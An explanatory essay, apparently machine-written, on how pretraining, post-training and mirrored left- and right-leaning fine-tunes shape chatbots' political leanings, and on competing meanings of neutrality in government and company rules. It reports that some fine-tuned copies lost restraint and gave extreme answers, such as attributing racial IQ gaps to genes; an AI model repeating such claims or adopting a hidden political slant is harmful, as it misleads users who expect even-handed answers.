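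The example answers may matter more than the ratings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four Llama and Qwen base models 550 questions on 11 subjects at intervals during post-training. When they trained the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, the probability that it gave a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, instead raised the probability of an answer in favour of immigration by 0.15.

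Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat has this effect because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take a side. If so, one company's policy of not taking sides can spread to other companies' models through their training data, without any rater choosing it.

Training on preferred and rejected answers usually changed the stances less, because the two answers often took the same side. But one training method raised support on climate questions by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. This kind of training could also change a model's positions substantially when the researchers built a dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers took different sides. Raters can therefore affect a model's politics if the answers they choose between differ politically.

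Direct evidence on OLMo's post-training data is mixed. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's positions on Supreme Court issues and its post-training data. But the researchers found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other, so they could easily have missed a link.

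Pretraining can also affect how a model learns from feedback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". The researchers then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. The experiment shows that the same ratings can produce different values in different models, although love and freedom don't correspond to left and right.

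*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped fine-tuning data between two base models and measured the resulting models' cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). These biases depended more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data. Repeating the swap with a political questionnaire could show how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute to political lean.

### Rewarding true statements

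Fulay and colleagues tested the accuracy theory by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes on each of four datasets, which covered facts from Wikipedia, science, everyday facts, and questions that tend to elicit false answers. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

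The researchers found very little political content in the training statements and removed it, so it doesn't explain this pattern. Style doesn't explain most of it either, because a simple model trained only on short sequences of words reproduced the pattern on just one of the four datasets.

The pattern across topics fits the theory poorly. The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where values matter at least as much as facts. Their left lean on climate change was less than a third as strong, and on the death penalty they favoured the right. The experiment also has no comparison model trained to prefer something unrelated to truth. Pythia was pretrained on The Pile, which had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of any pretraining dataset in Ceron and colleagues' study. The reward models may have inherited a left lean from it, as Christian and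 colleagues' models inherited their preference for love or freedom.

Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models trained on human preferences, whose results offer a rough check on the theory about harm and bigotry. All three favoured left-leaning statements, most strongly on climate change and animal rights. The lean was less than half as strong on gay rights and weaker still on immigration, the subjects where fear of bigotry should matter most. A broader aversion to harm might explain the strong lean on animal rights, but not the one on climate change.

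### One model before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, published in June 2026, Tam compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. She reused her partisan direction from the congressional tweets. A prompt's partisan score is

$$s = h \cdot \omega$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state at layer 18 and $\omega$ is the direction. On the tweets, Republicans averaged +0.080 and Democrats -0.086.

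She gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Some were political ("Abortion access in America should be"), others were about history or science, and a few had nothing to do with politics ("The best way to cook a steak is"). The base model's scores ranged from -0.500 to 1.253, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The assistant's ranged from -0.011 to 0.388, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

The completions also differed, with the base model tending to adopt whatever voice the sentence suggested. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own language, and one about the American Civil Liberties Union in the first person, as "we". Its completions described Medicare for All as "a disaster for the American people" and Donald Trump's presidency as "a disaster for the environment". The assistant described both organisations from an outsider's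 perspective and gave arguments for and against abortion access.

Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rebuilds each internal state from a few features in a large dictionary (here, 64 of 32,768). She read the tweets that activated each feature most strongly and identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. These features were sometimes active in the base model, but all five were at zero in the assistant for all 84 prompts.

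She also applied activation steering to both models, one feature at a time. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when steered with the anti-Biden feature and "a moral imperative" when steered with a progressive one. The assistant described the programmes neutrally both times.

Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes. She calls the result functional neutrality, meaning that the output is balanced but the model can still represent each side's way of talking. Functional neutrality can fail if something in a conversation, such as signs of the user's own politics, reactivates the partisan structure. A structurally neutral model would be safer in this respect because it would have no such structure to reactivate. But it may not be useful, since a chatbot needs to represent how each party talks to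 draft a speech for either one.

### How far the conclusion holds

The assistant's scores vary less than the base model's even when one outlier is excluded. That outlier, the sentence about the Heritage Foundation, scored 1.253, almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would fall from 0.235 to about 0.20, still nearly three times the assistant's.

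A more serious problem is that Tam learned the direction from the assistant and then applied it to the base model. Post-training changes which features a model uses, so a high score in the base model may not mean "Republican". She acknowledges this in a footnote and says that a partisan score for the base model would require a direction learned from that model. The base model's response to the political features suggests that they have political meaning there too. But the claim that post-training left the structure intact is still only partly tested, because no one has learned the direction separately in each version and compared the two. The features' labels are also loose, since one of the five was active on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

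Tam's earlier work, *The Amplifying Mirror*, contradicts the claim that post-training cut the connection to the output. Pushing the same assistant along the full partisan direction changed its writing, even on a question with no explicit politics. When asked for the best places in the United States to move to, the assistant named Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and three other inexpensive cities when pushed right.

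The pushes in the two experiments differed greatly in strength. At the highest setting in *The Neutral Mask*, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while the full direction moved it by 12. The assistant may not have responded to the single features because they pushed it only about an eighth as far along that direction. It is safer to say that post-training weakened the connection. This weaker claim still supports Tam's warning that the neutrality is fragile, at least in this model. She notes that larger models, or models with different post-training, may behave differently.

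Tam also suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced-choice questions, because the assistant wrote balanced text when it was free to qualify its answers. Forced-choice questions cannot be the whole explanation, since American readers and the Washington Post's coder found a left-leaning slant in free text from other chatbots. Tam judged the balance of the completions herself and reports no independent ratings. Her prompts never made the assistant choose a side, so her results cannot explain why it would lean left when forced to choose.

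## Models fine-tuned to the left and to the right

A company changes many things at once when it turns a base model into an assistant, so comparing the two versions cannot isolate the effect of political content. Researchers can come closer to isolating this effect by making mirrored fine-tunes, which are two copies of one model trained on matched datasets that differ mainly in whether they lean left or right.

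In a well-controlled pair, the left-wing and right-wing models are fine-tuned from copies of the same model, and their datasets contain answers to the same questions, in the same tone and with about the same amount of text. Otherwise, something other than politics may cause a difference between the copies. If the right-wing answers read like a textbook and the left-wing ones like a campaign speech, the copies will learn those styles too, and a judge could mistake style for ideology.

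A pair also shows how much of a shift has nothing to do with side. Let $b$ be the original model's score, and let $L$ and $R$ be the scores of the left-trained and right-trained copies. Then

$$\text{shared shift} = \frac{L+R}{2} - b \qquad\qquad \text{effect of side} = \frac{R-L}{2}$$

Suppose the original model scores -4 on the economic axis, the left-trained copy -5 and the right-trained copy +1. The political side of the training data moves each copy 3 points in its own direction, and the shift shared by both copies is 2 points to the right. A tester who had trained only the right-wing copy would have seen it move 5 points and attributed the whole change to the right-wing content. This calculation assumes that the two datasets have equally strong effects in opposite directions and that neither copy has reached the end of the scale. A third copy, trained on balanced answers to the same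 questions, can help check the shared shift.

### RightWingGPT

When Rozado announced RightWingGPT in February 2023, it had no left-wing counterpart. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his aim of giving a model "the opposite of the biases manifested by ChatGPT". He fine-tuned Davinci, a GPT-3 family model from OpenAI that shared a recent ancestor with ChatGPT. He chose the model's views himself: low taxes and light regulation, the traditional family and Christian morality, patriotism, military intervention abroad, and some loss of civil liberties in exchange for protection from crime and terrorism.

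According to his announcement, reposted in the Scanalyst forum thread *The Crazy Years*, the training data consisted of 354 answers to questions from 11 political tests and 489 longer answers. He curated them by hand, drawing partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He then had another model reword the questions, which brought the total to 5,282 examples. That is about six wordings for each answer, so the dataset contains far fewer ideas than its size suggests. The computing cost less than $300, including trials and testing.

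On the two-axis map, RightWingGPT landed near ChatGPT's reflection across the diagonal that runs from the authoritarian left to the libertarian right. This reflection turns a position $(x, y)$ into $(-y, -x)$, so if ChatGPT were at (-3, -6), its reflection would be at (6, 3). Reversing all of ChatGPT's answers would instead put it at about (3, 6), because a reversal keeps the strength of the lean on each axis, while the reflection swaps the two strengths.

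For a typical chatbot, the two kinds of opposite, reflection and reversal, are hard to tell apart. The 24 chatbots in Rozado's later study averaged (-3.69, -4.19), which has its reflection at (4.19, 3.69) and its reversal at (3.69, 4.19), half a point away on each axis. RightWingGPT's position also follows largely from the views Rozado picked, which were free-market on economics and traditional or authoritarian on much else.

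The test scores are weaker evidence than they appear because the model was trained on political tests. Rozado (2023) says in *Danger in the Machine*, a brief published in March, that he scored the model on different tests from those in the training data, so it could not simply have memorised the answers. But political tests tend to cover the same subjects, such as taxes, abortion and the death penalty, so a model trained on right-wing answers to 11 of them is likely to give right-wing answers on a twelfth. The brief also reports that a few people whom Rozado selected for a private demonstration had longer conversations with the model, and all agreed that its answers leaned right. Their judgement is better evidence about the model's ordinary writing, but if Rozado had told them the model's name, they would have expected right-leaning answers.

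RightWingGPT showed that one person could cheaply give a capable model a different political outlook. It cannot show where ChatGPT's outlook came from, because RightWingGPT did not go through the post-training that OpenAI gave ChatGPT.

### LeftWingGPT, DepolarizingGPT and PoliTune

Rozado later built three models: LeftWingGPT, a new RightWingGPT, and DepolarizingGPT, which was meant to lean neither left nor right. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that he made the left-wing and right-wing models from GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $2,000 in total. The training text included National Review for the right-wing model and The New Yorker for the left-wing model.

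Both models started from the same model, but the magazines differ in much more than politics. National Review mostly publishes political commentary, while The New Yorker also publishes fiction, criticism and long reporting. A difference between the fine-tuned models could therefore come from subject or style. The pair shows that fine-tuning can move a model either way, but it is a poor measure of how strongly each side's content shifts a model.

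Rozado concludes that fine-tuning plays a critical role in giving models political preferences. His three models show that fine-tuning can do this, but he accepts that they don't establish whether the companies' own fine-tuning did. He suggests that any lean from post-training may be unintended, because a model may learn cultural norms that aren't explicitly political and apply them to political questions.

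PoliTune, a 2024 method, uses a large open model, Llama 3 70B, to write partisan training data. Llama generates example answers for a chosen ideology, along with preferred and rejected answers, and researchers fine-tune an existing model on them. This takes far less computing than pretraining a model on partisan text. However, the fine-tuned model learns left-wing and right-wing views as Llama portrays them, and those portrayals may be caricatures.

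### Lessons in economics, opinions on crime

If preferences spread from one subject to another, a model trained only on economics should change its answers about crime. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* tests this with the cleanest left-right comparison so far. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. On that question, the right-leaning answer stresses that taxing capital discourages investment, the left-leaning one stresses that wealth is concentrated at the top, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. All three are in dry academic prose, and the instructions excluded parties, politicians and partisan vocabulary.

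The researchers then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the copies open-ended questions about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment, health and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 also scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). A copy's shift is its average score minus the original model's, so a negative shift means a move to the right, whereas on the Political Compass it would mean a move to the left.

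The original model averaged about 0.58. The right-trained copy's average fell by 0.186, to about 0.39, and the left-trained copy's rose by 0.168, to about 0.75. Training toward one side therefore moved the average by about 0.18, and the shift common to both copies was less than 0.01. The right-trained copy moved furthest on criminal justice, where its score fell by 0.32, although its training data never discussed crime. The shifts extended to everyday subjects such as holidays and food, but answers about whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious barely changed.

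Which copy moved more depends on the judge, so these averages do not show that right-wing data is slightly more powerful. Another set of results in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* puts both shifts at 0.20. GPT-4o, judging the same answers, found a larger shift in the left-trained copy (0.24 against 0.14), while Claude Sonnet 5 found a larger shift in the right-trained copy (0.21 against 0.15). Every judge agreed on the directions.

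As with persona prompts, a likely explanation is that the model has learned which views go together, such as support for low taxes and for long prison sentences. The researchers suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give the answers in its training data, then writes as that person on other subjects. They leave the mechanism for future work.

The fine-tuning also shifted answers to 160 questions about physical direction, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose the right-hand, clockwise, starboard or eastern option 47% of the time, the right-trained copy 54% and the left-trained copy 42%. Choices between east and west didn't change at all, so part of the effect is probably an association with the words "left" and "right" more than a political outlook.

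The same study compares fine-tuning with prompting. To test prompting alone, the researchers put five of the training examples in the system prompt and told the model to keep the same perspective and values on every subject. On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that training did. On the ten other subjects, the left-leaning examples moved the model by about 0.15, compared with 0.20 for training. The right-leaning examples moved it by only about 0.01.

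The paper recommends such prompts as a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute. The prompts predicted the effect of the left-leaning data well but missed nearly all of the effect of the right-leaning data. On criminal justice, they predicted a slight shift to the left, while the copy trained on the right-leaning data moved sharply to the right. A developer who relied on the prompts could release a model without noticing its new lean. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed it either, since both fine-tuned copies scored within one percentage point of the original on a set of school mathematics problems.

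### Music, finance and workplace advice

Economics is at least a political subject, so the researchers also tried musical taste. They trained one copy on 100 answers that favoured country music and another on 100 that favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. Afterward they gave the main copies the PCT:

| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | -8.38 | -8.10 |
| Left-leaning economics | -10.00 | -9.49 |
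| Balanced economics | -3.50 | -5.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | -4.00 | -6.62 |
| Left-leaning economics, conversational tone | -8.75 | -8.15 |
| Right-leaning economics, conversational tone | +1.38 | -5.95 |
| Left-coded music | -9.63 | -8.82 |
| Right-coded music | +3.38 | +6.10 |

The country-music copy moved across most of the map and ended in the authoritarian right quadrant. On the German Wahl-O-Mat, it agreed most with the AfD (88.8%), the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, while the original had agreed most with the Greens. The dataset contains no policy, but its answers about music express more than a preference for one genre and suggest a recognisable type of person. One recommends playing children the classics because the lyrics "aren't filthy", a moral judgement that social conservatives often make.

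Two more datasets resemble ordinary commercial work. One contains answers to 62 practical questions about business and finance, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank. Its right-leaning and left-leaning versions shifted the model by -0.135 and +0.131 on the ten other subjects, about three-quarters as much as the academic answers did. The other contains 50 pieces of workplace advice that strongly emphasize diversity and inclusion, and it shifted the model by +0.152. That advice is less innocuous than the paper's title implies, because it covers subjects that divide Americans by party, such as pronouns and unequal promotion.

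The study also used human-written text to check that the effect didn't depend on Claude's writing. Questions and answers from conservative and libertarian think tanks shifted the model by -0.07, and those from progressive think tanks shifted it by +0.11. The two sets differ in size, and one covers tax policy while the other covers guns, immigration and the minimum wage, so the comparison shows only that human text can have the effect too.

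Tone makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote the economics answers in a conversational style, keeping the same arguments, and found that this weakened the effect. In the judged answers, the right-trained copy's shift did shrink from -0.20 to -0.13. But on the PCT, the conversational copy moved more than twice as far to the right as the academic one, and it also moved further when the copies had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option. The judge may have been responding partly to the style of the academic copy's answers, or the conversational copy may have learned views that it expressed mainly when it had to choose.

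The order of the options also affected the forced choices. The right-trained academic copy picked the left-wing option 23% of the time when it came second and 62% when it came first. The average over both orders was 42%, compared with 70% for the original and 86% for the left-trained copy. The right-trained copy had therefore still shifted to the right, but a test that always put the right-wing option first would have exaggerated the shift by about 40%.

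### The balanced copy

The balanced copy also moved to the right. Its judged answers shifted by only -0.05 on average, but on the PCT it moved almost five points on the economic axis and ended half a point to the right of the right-trained copy. The researchers suggest that "balanced" economics still carries right-wing implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. This explanation is reasonable because a textbook account of taxes discusses efficiency and incentives, and a model that starts well to the left will move right if it learns to give both sides equal weight.

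Milder answers could also explain some of the move. The original model's coordinates are so extreme that it must have chosen "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for most propositions. A model that gave the mild left-libertarian answer to every proposition would score about (-6.0, -5.5), so the balanced copy could have reached its social score of -5.74 almost entirely by answering more mildly. To reach -3.50 on economics, it must also have switched sides on some propositions.

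The order of the balanced and right-trained copies is weak evidence of a real difference, because they are half a point apart and a single changed answer on economics can move a coordinate by more than that. The PCT also limited how far the left-trained copy could move. The original was only 1.62 points from the left-hand end of the scale, and the left-trained copy reached that end, so its smaller movement can't be used to judge the strength of left-wing data.

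The balanced copy is most informative about extreme answers. Given leading questions, the conversational right-trained copy attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between black and white Americans to genes, and the academic left-trained copy argued that redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. The judge scored answers to 85 questions about extreme right-wing views and 85 about extreme left-wing ones, from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1:

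| Copy | Right-wing questions | Left-wing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The balanced copy was as extreme as the right-trained one on right-wing questions, and the right-trained copy was slightly more extreme on left-wing questions than on right-wing ones. These scores suggest that fine-tuning on academic economics weakened the model's restraint in general and are poor evidence that it had acquired a right-wing ideology. The judged lean on other subjects is much better evidence, because there the two copies moved in opposite directions.

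### Smaller effects in Gemma and with mixed data

In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, the right-trained copy shifted by -0.04 and the left-trained copy by +0.09, a gap about a third as large as in GPT-4.1. The balanced copy shifted by -0.06, further right than the right-trained copy. When the copies had to choose between two options, they fell in the expected order. The left-trained copy chose the left-wing option 46% of the time, the balanced copy 32% and the right-trained copy 21%, compared with 39% for the original Gemma.

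Gemma may be less prone to this kind of generalisation than GPT-4.1, but the training method also differed. The researchers trained Gemma by adding a small set of parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, whereas they could not see how OpenAI's service altered GPT-4.1. Gemma shifted more when they added more parameters or made more passes over the data, so the size of the effect depends on both the model and the training.

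Developers often mix general examples into a specialised dataset to limit side effects. When the researchers added 200 ordinary requests about programming and everyday tasks to the 200 economics answers, the left-trained copy's shift shrank from +0.20 to +0.10 and remained significant on all ten subjects. The right-trained copy's shift shrank from -0.20 to -0.02 and remained significant on two of them.

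The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's existing left lean, which works against right-wing training. By the formula for a mirrored pair, mixing in general examples reduced the effect of side from 0.20 to 0.06, a fall of 70%, and added a shared shift of 0.04 to the left. The general examples thus diluted both kinds of political data. The shared shift may have occurred because GPT-4.1 itself wrote the answers to the general questions, which could have reinforced its usual way of answering. A balanced copy trained with the same mixture would help test this.

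### Two encyclopedias

In all of these experiments, researchers taught a model how to answer questions. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on encyclopedia articles and measured how the models treated users in an argument (*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*).

In their main experiment, simulated users spent five turns trying to persuade a model about the 62 PCT propositions. Each user argued from one of five political orientations, ranging from radical left to radical right, without stating it. In the stricter version, users of every orientation defended both sides of every proposition. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because it extends state power. Other language models judged whether the model had accepted the user's argument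 by the end.

Across four models from the Qwen and Llama families, acceptance was 13.6 percentage points higher for left-wing users than for right-wing users, after adjusting for the position defended and the style of argument. The users' politics were visible only in their reasoning, so the gap reflects a preference for certain kinds of argument and doesn't show that a model would treat two people differently if they made the same argument.

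To see whether training text could change the gap, the researchers found 52,304 political articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok. They trained two copies of each of two Qwen models with identical settings, one on the Wikipedia versions and the other on the Grokipedia versions. The table gives the left-wing users' advantage in percentage points.

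| Training text | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Grokipedia | -1.2 | +0.1 |

The topics, model and training were the same for both encyclopedias, so the difference in results, about 14 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger, is strong evidence that the text itself matters. But training on Wikipedia also moved the models. In the larger model, the fall was 5.7 points with Wikipedia and 14.2 with Grokipedia, so about 40% of the Grokipedia fall might have occurred with either source. In the smaller model, the share is a little under a fifth. Comparing only the original model with the Grokipedia copy would therefore overstate the effect of Grokipedia's slant.

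Elbouanani and colleagues describe the smaller model's preference as reversed, but the 95% confidence interval for its gap runs from -3.5 to +1.0, so the model may have had no preference. A gap near zero also doesn't guarantee fair treatment, because the gap would also shrink if a copy stopped accepting almost anyone's arguments. The published comparison of the smaller model's copies would hide such a change because it uses acceptance rates relative to an average.

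The articles contained more than 160 million tokens, thousands of times as much text as the 200 economics answers. The two studies measure different things, so the larger dataset didn't necessarily have a larger effect. It may take far more text to change a model with descriptions of the political world than with examples of how an assistant should answer.

### When neutral text moves the score

Kamal and colleagues appear to contradict these results. They fine-tuned four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets, in four pairs. Each pair used one type of task, with a neutral dataset and a political one:

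| Task | Neutral text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General conversations | American voters talking to chatbots about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics | Political questions and answers |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

Kamal and colleagues then gave every copy the PCT with ten prompts and several settings, for 2,693 completed tests. Across four models, four tasks and two axes, each type of text could move a coordinate significantly in 32 cases. Neutral text did so in 26 and political text in 24. They conclude that the political content of the training data makes no difference to the outcome.

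That conclusion is too broad, because the counts don't measure how far a score moved or in which direction. If one dataset moved a copy of a model two points to the left and another moved a second copy two points to the right, both shifts would count equally as significant, even though the copies would be four points apart. The study's detailed results show large gaps between the neutral and political copies, most of them more than a point. For example, film reviews barely changed Gemma's economic coordinate, while political news articles moved it by about 1.5 points.

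The political datasets also weren't built to favour a side. The news collection contains articles from the left, the right and the centre, which the model had to classify. Only the voters' conversations seem to lean one way, since they came from an experiment in which talking to a chatbot reduced support for the right. Kamal and colleagues thus varied the subject of the text, while a mirrored pair keeps the subject fixed and varies the side. The finding that political subject matter has no consistent effect is therefore compatible with the finding that left-wing and right-wing answers move a model in opposite directions.

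Their evidence that neutral text can shift a model's political score is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning on mathematics moved Llama 3's economic coordinate by 3.2 points, while fine-tuning on political questions and answers moved it by 0.4. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's by 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 for political news. Chance doesn't seem to explain the shifts, because copies trained on the scientific summaries from different random starting points had similar scores.

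One possible cause is that narrow training makes a small model less responsive to the content of the propositions. Its coordinate would then drift toward the centre from any starting point. An earlier version of Mistral 7B scored between -3.6 and -6.0 on economics in Röttger and colleagues' rewording test, so a drift of about four points would leave a similar model near zero. On a map, that would look like a large shift to the right in its political orientation.

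The balanced copy of GPT-4.1 fits the same pattern. It moved almost five points toward the centre of the PCT's economic axis, while its written answers on other subjects hardly changed. On a set of Pew survey questions, its answers were closer to those of both Democrats and Republicans than the original's were, which is consistent with its answers having become less extreme.

Comparing mirrored copies is more reliable than measuring how far a single copy moved, because drift that affects both copies cancels out. The left-trained and right-trained academic copies of GPT-4.1 ended six points apart on the economic axis and also separated on the Pew questions and in the judged answers. Kamal and colleagues could test whether their small models behave the same way by replacing each political dataset with a left-wing and a right-wing version and keeping the neutral dataset as a control. The Gemma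 results suggest they would find a smaller gap, along with a good deal of drift.

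## Whether neutrality is a choice

The copy of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained on balanced economics answers scored nearer the centre of the Political Compass Test than the original. Some people would therefore call it more neutral, but others would ask who decided that the answers were balanced. They could argue more generally that if data and feedback produce every default, a chatbot's apparent neutrality is its makers' choice.

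### Six meanings of neutrality

"Neutral" can describe at least six properties, and a chatbot can have one without the others:

- A central coordinate means that the chatbot scores near (0, 0) on a political questionnaire.
- Balance means that its answers present the main sides of a dispute.
- Abstention means that it declines to answer political questions.
- Symmetry means that it treats mirrored requests alike, such as requests for a speech supporting each party.
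- Cross-party approval means that readers of every party see no slant in its answers.
- Accuracy means that it reports what the evidence supports, whichever side benefits.

These meanings of neutrality lead to different responses to three hard questions: whether a country should conquer territory for its resources, whether human activity is warming the climate, and whether abortion should be legal.

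| Meaning | War of conquest | Climate | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinate | No guidance | No guidance | No guidance |
| Balance | Includes a case for aggression | Misrepresents the evidence | Informs the reader |
| Abstention | Withholds a judgement most people share | Withholds a known fact | Takes no side but gives no help |
| Symmetry | Depends on what the tester swaps | Needs a strong case for a false claim | Gives both sides equal help |
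| Cross-party approval | Depends on the readers' country | Some readers reject the accurate answer | Possible if the answer takes no side |
| Accuracy | Settles who invaded, not whether it was right | Settles the question | Settles only medical and legal facts |

A central coordinate gives no guidance because a chatbot could endorse conquest, deny that humans affect the climate and still score (0, 0) if its other answers offset those two.

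Whether a chatbot passes a test on the war question depends on what the tester swaps. If the tester swaps the names of the two countries, a chatbot can pass by condemning both invasions or by approving of both. If the tester swaps the position, asking for one essay against conquest and one in favour, the chatbot passes only by arguing equally well for each. Many people would want consistency between countries but not an equally good case for aggression. The Washington Post's test measured balance, so Gemini's argument for conquest counted in its favour.

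Staying neutral on a war may also help one side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites work on how neutrality in international conflicts often benefits the stronger nation. The comparison with a chatbot is loose, because a neutral state withholds weapons and sanctions, while a chatbot withholds only an opinion. The chatbot does more harm if it also refuses to say who invaded.

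On climate, only accuracy gives a clearly good answer, but it doesn't settle which policy to adopt. Evidence that humans are warming the planet does not determine how heavily to tax petrol, because that also depends on how people weigh present costs against future harm.

Balance and symmetry work best on abortion, because people on both sides can recognise their own view in the answer. A middle position, such as allowing abortion up to 15 weeks, is not neutral, because people who consider abortion to be killing and people who consider it a woman's right can both reject it.

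A chatbot that handled all three questions well would need more than one standard, along with a way to decide which one applies.

### What governments and companies have written down

President Trump's executive order of July 2025 requires accuracy and a kind of balance from language models. Its truth-seeking principle requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory (Federal Register, 2025). Its ideological neutrality principle forbids them to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion; text published by the White House).

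The truth-seeking principle gives a plain answer on climate. The neutrality principle is harder to apply to diversity programmes, because it defines one side's view as dogma. Brookings asks what the requirement means in practice, since it surely cannot mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. A model that set out the arguments for and against these programmes would meet most definitions of balance, but an official who considers the arguments in favour dogma could still object.

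According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. An unintended lean seems to fall outside that duty, although users would see the same slant either way. But a company that trains a model to be balanced intentionally encodes its own judgement of what balance is.

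The order applies only to what the government buys. Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). In December, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for federal agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It directs vendors seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq, and the guidance is due to expire on 11 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

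Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to only weak scrutiny. Self-evaluation is a particular problem when neutrality has six meanings. In the replication of the Post's test, the judge rated the same GPT-5.5 answers mostly balanced when it checked for missing arguments and mostly left-leaning when it checked for a preference, so a vendor could truthfully report either result.

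OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, applied different meanings of neutrality to different kinds of question. Under the spec, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but they should state clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

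These rules work well for climate and abortion. A war of conquest is harder to classify, because someone has to decide whether it is an open moral question or a violation of fundamental rights. That decision is a moral judgement, and it can change over time. Slavery was a bitter political dispute in the United States of 1850, and a chatbot that took no stance on disputed moral questions would not have condemned it.

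The 2025 document also instructed the model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These two standards can conflict. Suppose 40% of the public but only 3% of specialists accept a claim. In a 200-word answer, the claim would get 80 words if space were divided by public acceptance and six if it were divided by specialist opinion.

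OpenAI's own example of a balanced answer shows how hard it is to write one. In the approved reply on taxing the wealthy, higher taxes "can" generate significant revenue, and governments "can" use it to improve people's lives. The reply introduces the drawbacks with "may" and attributes several of them to opponents. The difference is slight, but a conservative reader could fairly call it a tilt.

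The document called refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because a refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. The model could still decline to give its own opinion, as long as it was willing to explain the dispute. Other companies that built products on OpenAI's models could change this default, for example by instructing the model to argue against affirmative action, and their users might not know. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and this promise, like the executive order, depends on intent.

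In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so a reversal on political questions is unlikely. In one new passage, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". This supports leaving moral and political conclusions to the user.

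Another addition could have the opposite effect. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. If a model applied this to politics, a conservative and a progressive could get different answers to the same question. However, according to Mowshowitz, the new text also warns against overgeneralising from a user's history. The Princeton study also found that ChatGPT's memory had only a small political effect.

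The revision also leaves more decisions to the model. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A question about conquest may be one such situation, in which case the model's training, more than any published rule, would determine which standard it applied.

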